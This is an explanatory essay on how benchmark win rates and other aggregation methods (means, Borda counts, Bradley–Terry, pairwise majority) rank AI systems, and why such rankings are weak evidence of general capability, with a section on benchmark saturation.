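# Whether win rates on fixed benchmark suites show general AI capability

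## What a win rate on a benchmark suite is, and what it is taken to show

Developers and researchers compare AI systems by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred school mathematics problems scored by the percentage a system answers correctly. A suite is several benchmarks that testers run and report together. A suite produces many scores per system, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to combine them. One way is to use the win rate, which is the share of comparisons, across opponents and benchmarks, in which a system scores higher than its opponent. Readers then tend to infer that the system with the highest win rate is the most capable in general, but that inference needs more support than the win rate alone.

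*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), for example, compared four agent harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a language model into an agent by preparing what the model reads, carrying out the actions it proposes and feeding back the results. The researchers ran each harness with the same three models on six benchmarks, whose tasks ranged from repairing code to office work spread over several simulated days. Every task got four attempts, 35,472 in all. They then compared the harnesses' average scores, two at a time, for each model on each benchmark.

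| Harness | With MiniMax M3 | With Kimi K2.7 | With Qwen3.6 | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 83.3% | 72.2% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Pi CLI | 44.4% | 55.6% | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| Codex CLI | 33.3% | 33.3% | 63.9% | 43.5% |
| DeepAgents | 38.9% | 38.9% | 27.8% | 35.2% |

Each harness was compared with three others on six benchmarks, using three models, for 54 comparisons per harness. OpenCode won 39 and DeepAgents won 19. Pi CLI scored 26.5 and Codex CLI scored 23.5, because they tied each other once and each got half a point.

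These figures rank harnesses, using the models as test conditions. An agent's score depends on both its model and its harness. Codex CLI, for example, came third overall but first with Qwen3.6. The researchers also ran Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 as a reference outside the ranking, and that pair had a win rate of 93.75% against the other pairings of model and harness. To rank models, a tester would have to hold the harness fixed and vary the model.

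### From scores to a win rate

The calculation starts from a table with one score per system per benchmark. The systems against which a given system competes are its opponent set. With *m* systems and *n* benchmarks, each system has *m* − 1 opponents on each benchmark and so takes part in *n* × (*m* − 1) comparisons. Its mean win rate is

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (*n* × (*m* − 1))

An invented table of three systems and four benchmarks shows how it works.

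| System | Reading (% correct) | Mathematics (% correct) | Coding (% solved) | Translation (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 61 | 40 | 35 |
| B | 79 | 58 | 40 | 38 |
| C | 70 | 64 | 22 | 31 |

Each system is compared with the other two on four benchmarks, which makes eight comparisons. System A beats both B and C on reading, for 2 points. It beats only B on mathematics (1 point), ties with B and beats C on coding (1½), and beats only C on translation (1). That makes 5.5 points out of 8, or 68.75%. The same count gives B 4.5 points, or 56.25%, and C 2 points, or 25%. C finishes last even though it has the best mathematics score.

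Each comparison splits one point between two systems, so the win rates in a complete table always average 50%. If all three systems improved but kept their order on each benchmark, their win rates would stay the same. A win rate therefore describes a system's position among the chosen opponents, and it can change when the opponents do. It is average rank expressed on a different scale. A's ranks are 1, 2, 1.5 and 2, which average 1.625, and (3 − 1.625) / 2 again gives 68.75%.

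A win rate also leaves out the margin of each win. With MiniMax M3, OpenCode scored 49.38 on VitaBench, one of the six benchmarks, against 49.25 for Pi CLI, and this counted as a full win. On LOCA-Bench, another of the six, Codex CLI scored 87 against OpenCode's 21, which also counted as one win.

### How suites arose, and what HELM did with them

A whole field could once focus on a single benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to ImageNet, on which a neural network easily beat rival image classifiers in 2012. One test seemed too narrow for language models, since the same model could answer questions, summarise articles and write code. Researchers therefore assembled collections of tests. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) each combined a small number of language-understanding datasets, and much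 larger collections such as BIG-Bench followed.

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models first mapped out the uses a language model might have and the qualities people might want from it. They then picked tests, so that anyone could see what the suite left out. They chose 16 core "scenarios", HELM's term for a task in a particular domain and language, and seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, robustness and toxicity. They tested 30 models.

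A broad win rate would have been hard to compute before HELM. A win requires two scores on the same test, but Liang and colleagues found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Test conditions also varied, and details of prompting could change one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues gave all the models the same prompts and raised coverage to 96%.

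HELM ranked models by their mean win rate across its 16 core scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) describes this rule as a variant of the Borda count. In a Borda count, a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower; here, the scenarios serve as the voters.

*HELM Lite*, the announcement of a lighter successor suite, explains why this rule was chosen. Averaging the scores would have been simpler, but the scenarios used different measures, and Liang, Mai and colleagues thought an average over them "dubious semantically". A percentage of correct exam answers and a translation-overlap score, for example, have no common unit. Asking which of two models scored higher on each scenario avoids this problem. They also noted that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which models were in the comparison.

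HELM's later leaderboards moved away from mean win rate. *VHELM* (2024), which covered 22 models that handle images as well as text, still had a column for it. By September 2025, when Stanford CRFM (2025) published a leaderboard for long documents, the summary column held a mean score. *HELM Arabic*, by Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, also reported a mean score that December. Neither announcement gives a reason. The most likely one is the drawback named in HELM Lite, that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. GPT-4.1's mean score of 0.588 on the long-document suite stays the same whichever models are added.

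The old objection to averaging still applies, however. That 0.588 combines 0.97 on multiple-choice questions with 0.174 on a measure of summary overlap, where no model in the table exceeded 0.176. According to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

### Wins that judges award

Some leaderboards use "win rate" to mean how often one model's answer is preferred to another's when the two are compared side by side. People choose the better answer on Chatbot Arena, and a language model chooses it on AlpacaEval. On a benchmark suite, a win instead means that one system got a better score than another, with each scored separately under the benchmark's scoring rule.

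Win rates based on human preferences can look the same arithmetically as those based on a benchmark suite. The leaderboard in *HUMAINE*, from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, gives a model one point for a win and half a point for a tie against each of 26 others, but the underlying data are human preferences. People may prefer an answer for its pleasing manner as well as its correctness. But users who compare models in an arena can ask new questions every day, which is an advantage over a fixed suite.

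A benchmark can also use a judge without changing the kind of win rate it produces. On VitaBench, Zhang and colleagues had a language model check each run separately against a list of requirements. The model never chose between two runs, so its marks are ordinary benchmark scores.

### The inference to general capability

Publishers of combined scores often present them as measures of capability. Liang and colleagues introduced HELM Lite as a benchmark for "the general capabilities of language models". Epoch AI, a research group, describes its Epoch Capabilities Index as an "aggregate measure of language model capability". HELM Lite and Epoch AI both produce a headline index, which is a single number that combines a system's scores across a suite by any method. A mean win rate is one such index. General capability means ability across a wide range of tasks, including tasks outside the suite,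 although researchers disagree on how to define it.

Getting from "this system has the highest win rate on this suite" to "this system is the most capable in general" takes four premises:

1. The aggregate reports the results faithfully. The leader did better on the suite as a whole, and its lead does not hang on an arbitrary choice about how to combine the scores.
2. The differences exceed noise. Another run, or a fresh draw of similar items, would leave the order as it is.
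3. The scores come from ability and not from fit to the tests.
4. The ability carries over to tasks outside the suite.

An overall ranking can be a poor guide to a particular kind of work even when every score is correct. OpenCode leads the harness ranking, but on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts, it lost to Codex CLI by wide margins with all three models. A buyer with that kind of work would choose badly by following the overall figure. OpenCode still led, and the order of the four harnesses stayed the same, when Zhang and colleagues combined the results using a measure they call Fit, which, unlike win rate, takes margins into account.

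Noise matters most when comparing systems with adjacent ranks. Pi CLI finished ahead of Codex CLI by three points out of 54. On Fit, which runs from 0 to 100, the gap between them was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 7.05, so it is unclear from the data which is better. OpenCode's lead is better supported, since its interval on Fit lies wholly above Pi CLI's. Perlitz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they resampled the test items in HELM. Adjacent models often swapped places, even with the full set of items, but models two places apart seldom did.

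The premise about ability excludes suite-specific fit, which is the part of a score that comes from adaptation to the suite and does not carry over to comparable new tasks. One source is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a system's training data. Liang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models they evaluated were. Scores can also understate ability. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 on HELM Lite because it was worse at following instructions, and the suite penalised correct answers in the wrong format. Liang and colleagues defended this strictness, arguing that a program reading the output needs the right format. Their point is fair, but the strictness makes the score a less accurate measure of how much medicine or law a model has mastered.

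Carry-over is the premise that goes furthest beyond the data. HELM Lite did not test open-ended instruction following, and its announcement included a warning not to over-interpret its rankings or those of any other benchmark. Still, some carry-over plainly exists. Stanford CRFM found a rank correlation of 0.90 between models' rankings on the long-document leaderboard and on HELM Capabilities, a suite of five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. A correlation of 1 would mean identical order. This is good evidence that results carry over from one suite to another, but weaker evidence that they carry over to work that resembles neither.

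Rejecting any of the four premises removes the win rate's support for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Suppose an examiner learns that the student with the top mark had seen the questions in advance. The mark is no longer a reason to call that student the best in the class, but the student may still be the best, and a new exam could show it. Some departures from a premise are also harmless. If contamination raised every system's score on a benchmark by the same number of points, the systems' order on that benchmark and their win rates would stay the same.

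## How the method of aggregation changes the ranking

Inferring general capability from a win rate assumes that the win rate summarizes the benchmark results accurately. The calculation alone can make that assumption false, even when every score is exact and every benchmark is sound.

Suppose a tester compares two systems, A and B, on five benchmarks. A scores higher on three and B on two, so their win rates are 60% and 40%. The tester then adds a third system, C, which comes last on the three benchmarks where A beats B and between them on the two where B beats A.

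| Benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

Each system now takes part in ten comparisons. A wins two on each of the first three benchmarks and none on the other two, so its total is six and its win rate stays at 60%. B wins one on each of the first three and two on each of the others, for a total of seven, or 70%. C wins two, or 20%. B now leads, although A's and B's scores have not changed and A still beats B on three of the five benchmarks.

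B overtook A because C loses to B on every benchmark but beats A on two. C looks like a weaker version of B with the same strengths and weaknesses, such as a smaller model the same developer trained on similar data. A developer could therefore move its best model ahead of a rival by also entering a weaker version of it. In their study of HELM, Perlitz and colleagues found that removing a low-ranked model could be enough to change the leader, and they concluded that mean win rate is unreliable and can be gamed.

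### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, carried the theorem over to AI by treating each benchmark as a voter and each system as a candidate. Their version covers every method that looks only at the order of the systems on each benchmark, as a win rate does. No such method can satisfy these four conditions together:

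- Non-dictatorship: no single benchmark settles the overall order regardless of the results on the others.
- Pareto efficiency: a system that ranks above another on every benchmark also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two systems depends only on their order on each benchmark, so adding or removing other systems cannot change it.
- Universality: the method gives a ranking for every possible pattern of results, with at least three benchmarks and at least three systems.

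A win rate has no dictator, since every benchmark supplies the same number of comparisons and the others together can outweigh any single one. It is also Pareto efficient. If A outscores B on every benchmark, A beats everything that B beats and also beats B, so A has more wins. Anyone can compute a win rate from any complete table of results, so it satisfies universality. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as adding C showed.

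Other methods that use only rankings must lack some other desirable property. Pairwise majority, for example, places one system above another if it scores higher on more than half of the benchmarks, so a third system cannot affect the comparison. But pairwise majority sometimes fails to produce a ranking, as shown by an example that Zhang and Hardt built to criticise the win rate. The example compares three models on nine benchmarks, then adds a fourth model.

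| Benchmarks | Order of models 1 to 3 | Order after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the nine | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Another three | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| The last two | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 initially tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. When model 4 is added, model 2 leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16 (the paper misprints 16 as 17), even though the original three models keep the same order on every benchmark. Pairwise majority can't identify a best model among the original three, because model 1 beats model 2 on six benchmarks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Pairwise majority therefore satisfies independence but not universality.

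Arrow's theorem does not cover methods that use the scores themselves. A system's mean score does not depend on its opponents, so adding C cannot reorder A and B. But Zhang and Hardt point out that if scores on one benchmark are spread much more widely than the rest, that benchmark can determine the ranking almost alone, which comes close to dictatorship.

### Varied suites and unstable rankings

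The theorem shows that reversals can happen, but not how large they are on real leaderboards. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing suites, which they call diversity and sensitivity.

Diversity is the extent to which the benchmarks in a suite disagree about the order of the models. To compute it for *n* benchmarks and *m* models, add up each model's ranks across the suite, take the difference between each total and the average total, square the differences and sum them. Calling that sum *S*,

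diversity = 1 − 12*S* / (*n*² × (*m*³ − *m*))

If every benchmark gives the same order, the rank totals are as far apart as they can be and diversity is 0. If the rankings are random, the totals are close together and diversity is close to 1. For A, B and C in the example, the rank totals are 9, 8 and 13, with an average of 10. *S* is therefore 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and diversity is 1 − 168/600, or 0.72.

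Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking moves after a change that should be irrelevant. For suites that rank by win rate, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models against each other, then searched the remaining models for the group whose addition would change that order most. Adding models cannot change the order in suites that rank by mean score, so for those they calculated the effect of replacing some of the correct answers in a benchmark's answer key with random ones. This noise pulls every model's score towards the level of guessing, which shrinks the gaps between models on that benchmark but should leave their order there unchanged. They searched for the mixture of noise across benchmarks that would change the overall ranking most.

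Across seven suites that rank by mean score, the more diverse suites tended to be more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 when sensitivity was measured as the share of model pairs that swapped places. GLUE, whose tasks are much alike, had a diversity of 0.16, and the noise could reverse 11% of pairs. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common-sense reasoning with mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and the noise could reverse 54%. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, across the eleven suites that rank by win rate. In more than half of these, adding models could move at least one top model half the maximum possible distance or more in the ranking.

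These are worst cases, because the search looks for the most damaging additions. The models that developers release next will usually disturb a ranking less. The relative measure also makes some movements sound larger than they are. Seven of the eleven suites tested image generators and included 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models, and moving half the possible distance means moving two places. In HELM, which has 67 models, the same relative movement would be about six places.

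The noise also may not be irrelevant. In the main test it could replace up to about 99% of a benchmark's answers, which nearly removes that benchmark from the average. Someone who wants all the benchmarks to count equally has reason to object. But even when at least half of the answers on every benchmark stayed intact, noise could change the order of 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model 45% of the possible distance.

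Six near-copies of one mathematics test would rank models very consistently, but only at mathematics. A suite needs varied tests to measure general capability, and the more the rankings differ from test to test, the more the overall order depends on the method of combining the results. On HELM Lite, a broad suite, GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate, but Liang and colleagues reported that five other models each came first on at least one scenario, including Yi 34B on questions about stories and Palmyra X V3 on translation.

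### Rankings with structure

Arrow's theorem assumes that any pattern of rankings can occur. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue that real evaluation results are more orderly, and that the impossibility disappears if they are orderly in the right way. Their voters are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, that rank the same models on one dataset, whereas Zhang and Hardt's voters are whole tasks. The reasoning also applies to Zhang and Hardt's case, but the numbers come from a different problem.

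Gordienko and colleagues found both majority cycles and violations of independence in HELM's results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, Qwen1.5 was the fastest of the three, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. Together, the three metrics produced a majority cycle. The researchers searched other sets of three metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. To test independence, they ranked models by their average rank across accuracy, speed and length. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

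The proposed solution relies on single-peakedness. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower as one moves away from it in either direction. For example, the line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones, with the speed metric peaking at one end and accuracy nearer the other.

Rankings of three models are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last, since that model can be placed in the middle of the line. On the subject of human aging, the metrics ranked two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 as follows.

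| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (November) | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-4 (November) |
| Length | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) |

Each metric ranks a different model first, but the June version of GPT-4 never comes last. It beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics, and GPT-3.5 beats the November version on two, so majority comparisons put the June version first, GPT-3.5 second and the November version third. On formal logic, where the cycle appeared, each of the three models came last on one metric.

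The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority gives a consistent order if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Under these conditions, it also satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universality, which no longer applies because single-peakedness rules out some patterns of rankings.

To see how often rankings are single-peaked, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, which gave 3,486 settings. A setting passed if its rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects, and 1,426 settings (41%) did. Of these, 411 came from a group of 415 settings where passing was easy because all the metrics measured accuracy and differed only in how strictly an answer had to match the key. Among settings that also included speed or length, 33% passed. Sixty of the 83 sets of models were random draws of only three to five models,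 and larger sets passed less often, so a leaderboard with dozens of entries is less likely to pass than most of the sets in the study. However, pairwise majority can give a consistent order even when rankings aren't single-peaked. It gave one in 94% of all the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

When rankings are single-peaked, pairwise majority produces no cycles, but adding a model can still change the order of two others by win rate. The rankings of A, B and C are single-peaked because B never comes last, yet adding C moved B ahead of A in win rate. Pairwise majority puts A ahead of B with or without C.

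A simple check on any leaderboard is whether the system in first place beats each rival on a majority of the benchmarks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, counting each task as one vote. They found a model that beat every other on a majority of tasks among 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and again among 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In both suites, at least first place would stay the same if someone added a model that loses to the leader on most tasks. A leader that passes this check has a much better claim to have done best on the suite than one that only has the highest win rate.

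### What each method keeps and discards

If one system has the best score on every benchmark, all the usual methods rank it first or tied for first. The methods can give different rankings when the benchmarks order the systems differently. The example below uses three invented systems and eight benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100.

| System | Benchmarks 1 to 5 (each) | Benchmarks 6 and 7 (each) | Benchmark 8 |
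|---|---|---|---|
| P | 71 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 70 | 95 | 5 |
| R | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Suppose three models, P, Q and R, are tested on eight benchmarks. P narrowly wins five and does badly on the other three. Q scores about as well as P on those five, very well on two of the others and very badly on the last. R performs consistently across all eight. Each model ranks first under at least one common method of aggregating the scores.

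| Method | P | Q | R | Can a new system reorder the others? | Can a change of units on one benchmark reorder them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 51.9 | 68.1 | 65 | No | Yes |
| Median | 71 | 70 | 65 | No | Yes |
| Interquartile mean | 58.3 | 70 | 65 | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 44.1 | 54.3 | 65 | No | No |
| Win rate and Borda count | 68.75% | 56.25% | 25% | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Yes | No |

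The mean takes account of every margin, so Q's two scores of 95 put it first. Its weakness is that it treats a point on one benchmark as equal to a point on any other. Suppose one model scores 80 on an exam and 30 on a translation measure, while another scores 78 and 33. The second has the higher mean, 55.5 against 55. If the same translation results are reported on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.30 and 0.33, the means become 40.15 and 39.17 and the first model leads.

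The median is the middle score, or the average of the middle two when the number of benchmarks is even. A few extreme scores have little effect on it, but for the same reason it doesn't penalize P for failing three of the eight benchmarks. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of a system's scores and averages the rest, so it uses more of the data than the median does and still ignores extremes. For Q, it discards the very low score on benchmark 8 along with the two very high ones. Ignoring an extreme score makes sense if a bug in the test caused it, but not if it reflects a real weakness that a buyer would want to know about.

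The geometric mean of a system's *n* scores is the *n*th root of their product. Doubling a score from 5 to 10 raises it as much as doubling one from 50 to 100. Low scores therefore pull it down sharply, and R ranks first because it has none. Multiplying all the scores on one benchmark by a constant multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the choice between percentages and fractions no longer affects the ranking. But a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and subtracting the score that guessing would earn can still change the order. The geometric mean is one of the power means, a family of averages that can also measure how broad a system's abilities are.

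Because a win rate ignores margins, P's five one-point wins over Q count for more than its two 75-point losses. P could raise its 71s to 100 without raising its win rate. Differences due to noise can also count as much as real ones, since a small gap counts as a full win. The advantage of ignoring margins is that the benchmarks need no common unit. The Borda count gives P 11 points, Q 9 and R 4, and dividing these by 16 gives their win rates. Leaderboards that publish Borda points therefore depend on the opponent set in the same way.

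Bradley–Terry is a statistical model of contests. It assigns each system a rating *r*, chosen so that the probability that system *i* beats system *j* is as close as possible to the observed results, with

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ))

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same relationship on a different scale. The model is most useful when the table has gaps, because it accounts for the strength of the opponents each system met. When every pair meets equally often, it gives the same order as the win rate, because the fitting procedure matches each system's expected number of wins to its actual number, and a higher rating always means more expected wins.

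Bradley–Terry discards information about which system is good at what. P beats Q on six of eight benchmarks, or odds of 3 to 1, and Q beats R on seven of eight, or 7 to 1. Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, so P should beat R with odds of 21 to 1, or about 95% of the time. P actually beats R on five of eight benchmarks, or 62.5%, so no set of three ratings can fit all three results. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) makes the general point that when performance varies by category, there may be no single rating that reproduces the win rates obtained by adding up the categories. Other indices replace wins and losses with a statistical model of ability fitted to the scores themselves.

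HELM's designers have used both ranks and scores to aggregate results. According to Gordienko and colleagues, the designers chose mean scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025 because win rates depend on which models are compared and are sensitive to small variations in scores. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, since each method removes one arbitrary influence and introduces another.

### The choice of benchmarks

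*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani et al., 2021) examined several widely used sets of machine-learning benchmarks and found that choosing different tasks could also significantly change which methods came out ahead. A method may therefore look superior partly because the field settled on tests that suit it.

The ranking in the small table at the start, which has scores for reading, mathematics, coding and translation, also depends on which tests are counted. System A led over all four, but B leads on coding and translation alone, with 87.5%, and C leads on mathematics alone. On mathematics and translation together, all three systems tie at 50%. None of these selections is absurd, and a developer who could choose among them after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding a favourable one to advertise.

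Weighting raises the same difficulty. Even equal weights make the ranking depend on how testers divide the material into benchmarks. If they split one mathematics benchmark into algebra, geometry and statistics and report each separately, mathematics counts three times. Switching from win rates to means does not help, because every method in the table above starts from a list of benchmarks that testers have already chosen.

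### What a win rate rewards

A win rate counts every opponent on every benchmark, so it favours systems that always rank near the top over systems that only sometimes rank first. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) shows this on TabArena, a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. The study added an imaginary model that ranked sixth on every dataset, and it came first under both Elo and average rank, which order TabArena's models almost identically to win rate.

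A hypothetical system that comes sixth on every dataset can still rank first by average win rate. Among 51 systems, it would beat 45 of its 50 opponents each time, for a win rate of 90%. A specialist that comes first on some datasets and last on all the others would have to come first on 90% of the datasets to match it. The hypothetical system would rank first if a few poor results kept every real system's win rate below 90%.

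Whether a ranking should put a system that is sixth on every dataset above an erratic specialist depends on what the reader wants to know. Evenness is part of what people mean by general capability, so a measure of it should arguably rank the consistent system higher. But "most capable" also suggests a system that one would pick for hard problems, and on each dataset, five other systems do better.

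The emphasis on breadth makes a win rate harder to inflate by training on the test. In their study of rigging, Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks each model's developer would have to include in the training data to bring that model to the top of the ranking. They assumed that training on a task would give the model a perfect score on it and leave its other scores unchanged. The figures are medians over all the models.

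| Method | Tasks needed on MMLU (of 57) | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

If models are ranked by mean score, a model that answers 30% of the questions in one subject correctly can gain up to 70 points there, which can make up for small deficits in many other subjects. With a win rate, the same improvement counts only through the number of opponents the model overtakes in that subject.

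Most of the models behind these medians started far from the top, however, and cheating is more likely to matter among models near it. Under every method, few models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share was 0.98% under the mean, 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority, so the win rate was no longer the hardest method to cheat near the top. On MMLU, three of 22 models could reach first place this way under the mean and one under the win rate, which is too few to compare. These results are compatible with the finding of Perlitz and colleagues that win rates can be gamed. Training on a few of the tests is a hard way to raise a win rate, but a developer can still manipulate it by influencing which other models appear in the table.

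Developers can also respond honestly to a win rate, by building the kind of system it rewards. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this for the other kind of win rate, where users choose among models. In the paper's mathematical model, each AI system's answers have a set value for each kind of task. Users tend to choose the better answer but make mistakes, especially when the answers are close in value. A developer entering the market has a fixed amount of value to spread over the tasks and wants users to pick its system as often as possible.

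In one of Donahue and Raghavan's examples, there are two tasks, and an existing system has a strength of 5 units on each. An entrant with 8 units does best by dividing them unevenly. If it puts 4 on each task, users pick it 27% of the time. If it puts all 8 on one task, they pick it 95% of the time there and 1% on the other, for an average of 48%. With 12 units, an even split does better, winning 73% of choices compared with about 50% for full specialisation, because once users nearly always choose the entrant on a task, improving it further there adds hardly any wins. Donahue and Raghavan prove that an entrant above a certain strength, which is 20 units in this market, always does best by equalising its win rate across tasks.

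Users might prefer the specialist, because the answers they choose on the two tasks have a total expected value of about 17 with full specialisation, compared with about 11.5 with the even split of 12 units. The total is higher because users can take the excellent new system for one task and keep the old one for the other. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users pick an answer by the value of that answer. A developer who wants to maximise this measure has a reason to keep improving a system on tasks where it already wins.

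A win rate on a benchmark suite should push developers in the same direction, and more abruptly. Once a system has the top score on a benchmark, improving it there adds no wins against the current field, so the developer does better to work on the benchmarks where it still loses. It is less clear how much this would change real systems. Donahue and Raghavan repeated their analysis with scores from MT-Bench-101, which tests conversation skills on 13 kinds of task, each scored out of 10. They gave an imaginary newcomer 120 points to distribute. It maximised its win rate by scoring between about 6 and 10 on every task, and its weighted win rate by scoring 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other. The limit of 10 points per task left it little room to specialise beyond abandoning one task.

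The weighted version also requires users to score the quality of answers as well as choose between them, and people's scores are often inaccurate. Its advantage also depends on users being able to switch between systems. Someone who must use one model for everything has less to gain from a market of specialists, and may be well served by the all-rounders that an ordinary win rate encourages.

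## Saturation: when the top systems can no longer be told apart

Even a faithful aggregate can rank systems by luck. A benchmark has a limited number of items, so a system that scores 90% on one set might score 89% or 92% on another equally hard set. The second premise is that the differences behind a win rate are larger than this noise. This is least likely to hold among the best systems, whose scores tend to be close together.

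The usual measure of the noise is the standard error. For a system that gets a share *s* of *n* independent items right, it is √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*). A score of 90% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.95 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 88.1% to 91.9%. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the score that the system would get on an endless supply of similar items.

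### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a system can reach in practice. The ceiling may be below 100% because some benchmarks, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mark some correct answers wrong. If the top scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated.

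Stagnant scores can rise abruptly when a benchmark still has room for a better system, whereas a saturated benchmark has almost none. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark from the company Mercor, four leading models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, each with a margin of error of more than six points. In June 2026, Anthropic's new model scored 65.5%, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

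Systems can exceed human level on a test before it saturates. If experts average 70% and three systems score 80%, 86% and 92%, all three beat the expert average, but a test with enough questions can still rank them.

Near-ceiling scores on a good test mean that systems have mastered the task, and a tie between the top systems is then the correct result. But a test can also saturate because it is too small or too easy to reveal differences that matter elsewhere. The scores look the same either way, so distinguishing the two cases requires a harder test of the same ability.

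### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues devised an index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard. It has four steps:

1. Take the scores of the top five systems, written as fractions, and call the highest *s*₁ and the fifth *s*₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them, SE = √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*ₑ). Here *n*ₑ is an "effective" number of items, by default the square root of the actual number.
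3. Divide the gap by its standard error, *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
4. Calculate the index, e^(−*R*²).

The index is 1 when the five systems tie and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low from 0.01 to 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. They used the square root of the number of items because the benchmarks in their study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full number, the largest benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever register as saturated.

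That choice makes a large difference. Suppose the top score on a 1,000-item benchmark is 0.92 and the fifth is 0.90.

| | Default (square root) | All items count |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of items | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Gap in standard errors (*R*) | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| Saturation index | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

The same scores can therefore land near either end of the scale. The categories also don't match the usual test of significance, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. In the right-hand column, saturation is "low" on the index, but the gap between the first and fifth systems is only 1.56 standard errors, which is too small to be statistically significant.

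The index is more dependable for ranking benchmarks than for assigning them to categories. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item in full, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one.

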